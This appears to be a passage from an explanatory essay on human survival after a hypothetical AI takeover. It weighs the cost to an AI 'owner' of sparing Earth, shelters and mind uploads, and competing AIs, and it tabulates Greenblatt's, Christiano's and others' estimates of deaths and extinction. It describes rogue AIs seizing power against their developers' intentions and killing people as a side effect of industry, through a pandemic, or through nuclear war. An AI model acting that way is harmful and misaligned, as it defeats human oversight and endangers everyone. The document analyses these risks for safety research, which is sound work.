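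If supplies kept flowing, the pause would add to the time people have before industry overheats the planet. If industry doubles every year, overheating takes about nine years, so a four-year pause would extend that time by almost half. If industry doubled every month, people would have only nine months without the pause, so the pause would make up most of the time they had left.

### Shelters and recordings

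Greenblatt estimates for Redwood Research that getting everyone into shelters would probably take less than a month, which assumes a great deal of industry. Moving eight billion people in a month means moving about 270 million a day, roughly twenty times as many as the world's airlines carry. An AI that had just taken over could not do that, but one with hundreds of times today's industry probably could, or could build the shelters close to where people live. Greenblatt has this later stage in mind and suggests that the AI could improve the shelters as it grew richer.

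An AI could keep recordings of people's minds without keeping their bodies alive, but nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail to make them. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought that an AI with a slight interest in people would still prefer recordings to shelters, because it could sell them both to aliens who might want people to flourish and to aliens who might only want to study them. The AI could also rebuild the solar system later for a buyer who wanted the original setting. Greenblatt replied that shelters would use few extra resources, and that anyone willing to pay for human survival would probably care what people themselves wanted.

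Whether a recording counts as survival depends partly on consent. Greenblatt counts being recorded as death if the person would object even after thinking it over, or if nobody ever runs the recording. He expects that an AI with any motive to run the recordings would do so, since running them would take so few resources. Another commenter thought that many people, particularly religious people who expect their souls to live on, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to an alien zoo.

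An owner could save even more effort by letting everyone die and starting humanity again later. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about a future in which people survive without power, one participant describes how this might work. The AI would keep genetic data and internet archives, and other AIs would pose as human society while the first new children grew up. Humanity would have a future, but for people alive today the result would be the same as a short pause.

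### How the price of sparing Earth falls

Lasting survival on a habitable planet looks like the most generous of the three outcomes. It would hold the owner back the most at the start and hardly at all later. Sparing Earth holds the owner back mainly by slowing industry that is still there, and as the owner expands, a shrinking share of its industry is on Earth.

Suppose the owner stops all industry on Earth and waits until its factories in space have grown enough to replace what it gave up. If industry in space doubles every eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, a patient owner would lose the following.

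| Share of industry already in space | Time to catch up | Share of everything it could reach that it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 years | 1 part in 1.2 billion |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 part in 2.5 billion |
| 50% | 8 months | 1 part in 8 billion |
| 99% | 3.5 days | 1 part in 570 billion |

After that, the owner gives up only Earth's rock and the sunlight that falls on it. Greenblatt estimates that after the first few decades, even giving people a whole star would take far less than 10^−20 of all galactic resources, which fits Ord's count of at least 10^21 stars within reach. The owner would then give up at least 800 billion times less than when 1% of industry was in space.

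Greenblatt limits this claim to patient AIs that have no special preference for resources near Earth. But an impatient AI's loss from sparing Earth also falls steeply. An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year would lose about 4% of everything it valued by waiting 4.4 years. If it cared only about the solar system and had finished its Dyson swarm, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take less than a billionth of its energy. Giving up Earth's rock would be a larger loss, because Earth has half the total mass of the rocky planets. For an AI that wanted to turn Earth itself into a data centre, the loss might not fall at all.

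A delay could become permanent because sparing Earth would take a smaller share of the owner's resources as more of its industry moved to space. A patient owner willing to give up at most one part in 100 billion of its resources for people would not spare Earth with 1% of its industry in space, but would with 99% there. If something else, such as a wish to study the rainforests first, had kept it from filling Earth with factories in the meantime, people would still be there when sparing Earth came within that limit. Their survival would depend on whether that happened before the surface overheated.

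Once the owner had reached that point, its own expansion would never again make sparing Earth a bigger sacrifice. An owner that found Earth worth sparing one year would find sparing it even easier the next, unless its values changed or it came to see people as a threat.

US history offers a loose parallel. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay on AI futures that begin well, notes that the United States kept taking land from Native Americans as it spread across the continent, and gave some back once its control was secure, though the returned land was not particularly good. This suggests that a dominant power can become generous once generosity is easy, but that it may also choose what the others get.

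In later years, people seem likely to survive without power across a wide range of AI concern for them. Keeping Earth habitable would then take perhaps 10^−21 of the owner's resources, while real power-sharing might take a thousandth, which is a billion billion times more. Any level of concern between those two would leave people alive without power. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called this kind of survival a very fragile equilibrium, since people would die out if AIs valued them a little less and get a real share of power if AIs valued them a little more. That may be fair for the early years, before keeping Earth habitable takes so small a share of the owner's resources.

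### Why a low price does not save people from an indifferent owner

Leaving Earth alone would always mean giving up some gain, and an AI wholly indifferent to people would give up nothing for them. It would use Earth even if its gain were only one part in 10^30.

Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes tried to show how large that gain might look. A future computer might carry out 10^35 operations per second per kilogram. If a person needed a hundred times their own weight in supplies and surroundings, that matter could instead perform 10^39 operations every second, as many as all existing computers would perform in about three billion years. The commenter concluded that an AI would not keep people alive in their bodies.

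But as a share, the same amount is tiny. All of humanity, with a hundred times its weight in supplies, would need about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. The earlier disagreement about shares and absolute amounts applies here too, since an owner with a slight concern for people might care about either figure. It doesn't matter if the owner is indifferent to people.

An owner could also care slightly about keeping people alive and still fail to act on it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that have little to do with their other work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want people alive and never get around to keeping them alive. An indifferent owner might leave a distant planet alone out of neglect, but the owner's first factories would already be on Earth.

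### Whether a delay would last among competing AIs

Competing AIs might gain more from taking a protected Earth as time passed. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* grants the hopeful assumptions that the AIs are moderately likely to be somewhat kind, that defences stop any one of them from suddenly taking over, and that Earth becomes a protected zone. It still expects most biological humans to die or die out 10 to 80 years later, and calls 80 years very unrealistic.

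The essay applies Hanson's reasoning about colonists to AIs near Earth, where a single lineage that grabs resources could outgrow the rest. Once the AIs have used up the rest of the solar system, Earth is the only untouched matter left nearby. The AIs deciding what to do with it may be thousands of generations removed from the ones that promised to protect it, since one year for people could be hundreds or thousands of years of experience for AIs.

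The essay's remedy is for AIs that care about something besides growth to become dominant early and stay dominant, which amounts to a sole owner with the right values. By its own account there is a lot of uncertainty, and easy defence could slow the process. But even if the estimate is right, a promise that lasted 40 years would cover most of the remaining life of an average person alive today.

Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues the opposite, that people would be safer with several AIs than with one. Under a single AI, human survival would depend on what that AI chose to do. Competing AIs might block each other's attempts to wipe people out, especially if one of them thought human extinction would help its rivals more than itself. They might also be too busy with each other to bother with people, who could recover and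 secretly grow stronger.

Wu's argument is reasonable for deliberate extermination, because one AI can shoot down a weapon that another launches at a city. It is much weaker for side-effect extinction, which involves no attack to block.

### What people could do with the time

Wu suggests that people could secretly grow stronger, but trying this would be dangerous under a single dominant AI, which would have nobody else to watch. As Soares argues, the AI would have a reason to kill people because they might build another superintelligence. Extra years would help people only if the AI did not think they were using the time to grow stronger.

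People could use a delay to try to persuade the AI. In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti accepts that an AI would probably already know the letter's arguments and be able to refute them. The letter is public partly so that other people might improve them. A delay would give people time to find better arguments, though an AI that thinks much faster than they do would probably find them first. The years before a takeover seem more useful for this, since people can then still choose how to train the AI that will hear the arguments.

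Some people might have their bodies or brains frozen after death, as cryonics companies already offer, in the hope that future technology can bring them back. One participant in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment* thought a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct a mind from the structure of a frozen brain. The containers lose about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day, so somebody has to top them up every few days, or at least every couple of weeks. Another participant doubted that this supply would survive a period of upheaval, and that the restored mind would be the same person. After a takeover, the frozen people would also depend on the owner to keep them cold and later revive them.

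The same essay argues that people's main chance of getting a larger share of the future comes earlier, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, and that this period could last longer than most people expect, perhaps decades. The first AIs as capable as people might be afraid to build a superintelligence whose values they could not control, so they might press for a pause. One commenter thought this unlikely and expected any such AI to want faster progress. Nobody has evidence from AIs that powerful, but a delay would be far more useful to people if they could still bargain than if they could only wait.

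### How many people might die

Several people have put numbers on deaths after an AI takeover. They are personal judgements, and they count different things.

| Source | What the estimate counts | Chance, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | More than 99% of people killed | 50% |
| | Everyone killed | 33% |
| Greenblatt, later edit of the same comment | More than half of people killed | 40% |
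| | More than 99% killed | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions of deaths | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | Human extinction | 25% |
| Greenblatt, later discussion of the notes | More than half of people dead because of industrial expansion | 35% |
| | Something effectively like extinction | 25% |

The 2023 figures come from the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* In the 2025 notes, a takeover means that AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, unless they get it by making deals with people and mostly keeping them. Extinction means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years, so an owner that left Earth alone for 400 years and then destroyed it would not count as causing extinction. Death includes changing people against their will in ways they would find about as bad as dying.

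The notes put expected deaths at about 50% of everyone now alive. This combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance of a future in which about 35% of people die on average. Greenblatt reached the extinction figure by combining a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone if industrial expansion does not, and a 4% chance from AIs that actively want to kill or transform people. Together these come to about 22%, which Greenblatt rounded up to 25%.

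Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people from about 25%, in the notes, to 35%. His later estimate of 25% for something like extinction may also refer only to industrial expansion, but that is less clear. If it does, and his other figures stay the same, his estimate of the total chance of extinction rises from about 22% to about 32%.

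Yudkowsky and Soares expect much worse. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", but give no percentage. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, a warning rather than a claim of certainty.

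Some people would not consider it as great a disaster for humanity to survive long-term without power as to go extinct. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal online survey, about 80% of the 21 people who answered a question about the meaning of "doom" did not count such survival as doom. Soares cares more about losing the rest of the universe, and that loss would be nearly the same whether or not humanity survived. Another participant in the 2023 discussion replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

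### Which estimates depend on the number of AIs

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk from industrial expansion depends partly on competition. He starts with a 15% chance that AIs have no motive at all to keep people alive. If they have one, he sees a 20% chance that it is too weak to help, because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other, or fail to act sensibly on it. That adds 17 points, for a total of 32% before later adjustments. He does not say how much of the 17 points comes from racing. If all of it did, having a sole owner would cut the risk roughly in half. If a third did, the risk would fall by about six points.

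Competition probably also raises the number of deaths during the takeover. Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from killing many people, for instance with a pandemic. Failed attempts to seize power could also kill many people. One commenter worried that an AI might start a nuclear war to preempt a rival's coup. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

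Another commenter thought the number of AIs mattered much less than how powerful the leading one was. An AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so it would have good reason to kill people whether or not it had competitors. On this view, people are most likely to survive a takeover if one AI pulls so far ahead that it doesn't need to fear them. Greenblatt disagreed that a weaker AI would need to kill people on a mass scale, since it could gain control gradually and avoid provoking a response. His 4% estimate for AIs that actively want to kill or transform people doesn't depend on how many AIs there are.

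Christiano's estimate depends most on competition, because he thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. He gives no separate figure for a single dominant AI, but by his reasoning the risk should be well below 50%.

The estimates are much more sensitive to whether AIs care about people at all. A reader of the notes on the Redwood Research site put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10% to 15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. The reader gave a 1% chance that AIs would care because of values picked up in training, 1% because of bargains with humans in other branches of a quantum universe, and 5% to 10% because of trade with aliens. With a 12% chance of caring and Greenblatt's other starting figures, people would survive industrial expansion about 10% of the time. Removing competition entirely would raise that only to 12%.

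For Yudkowsky and Soares, the number of AIs matters even less. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, also on the book's website, they say AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". If they are right, a single dominant AI might give people a few more years than competing AIs would, but it would never matter to that AI that sparing Earth meant giving up less and less.
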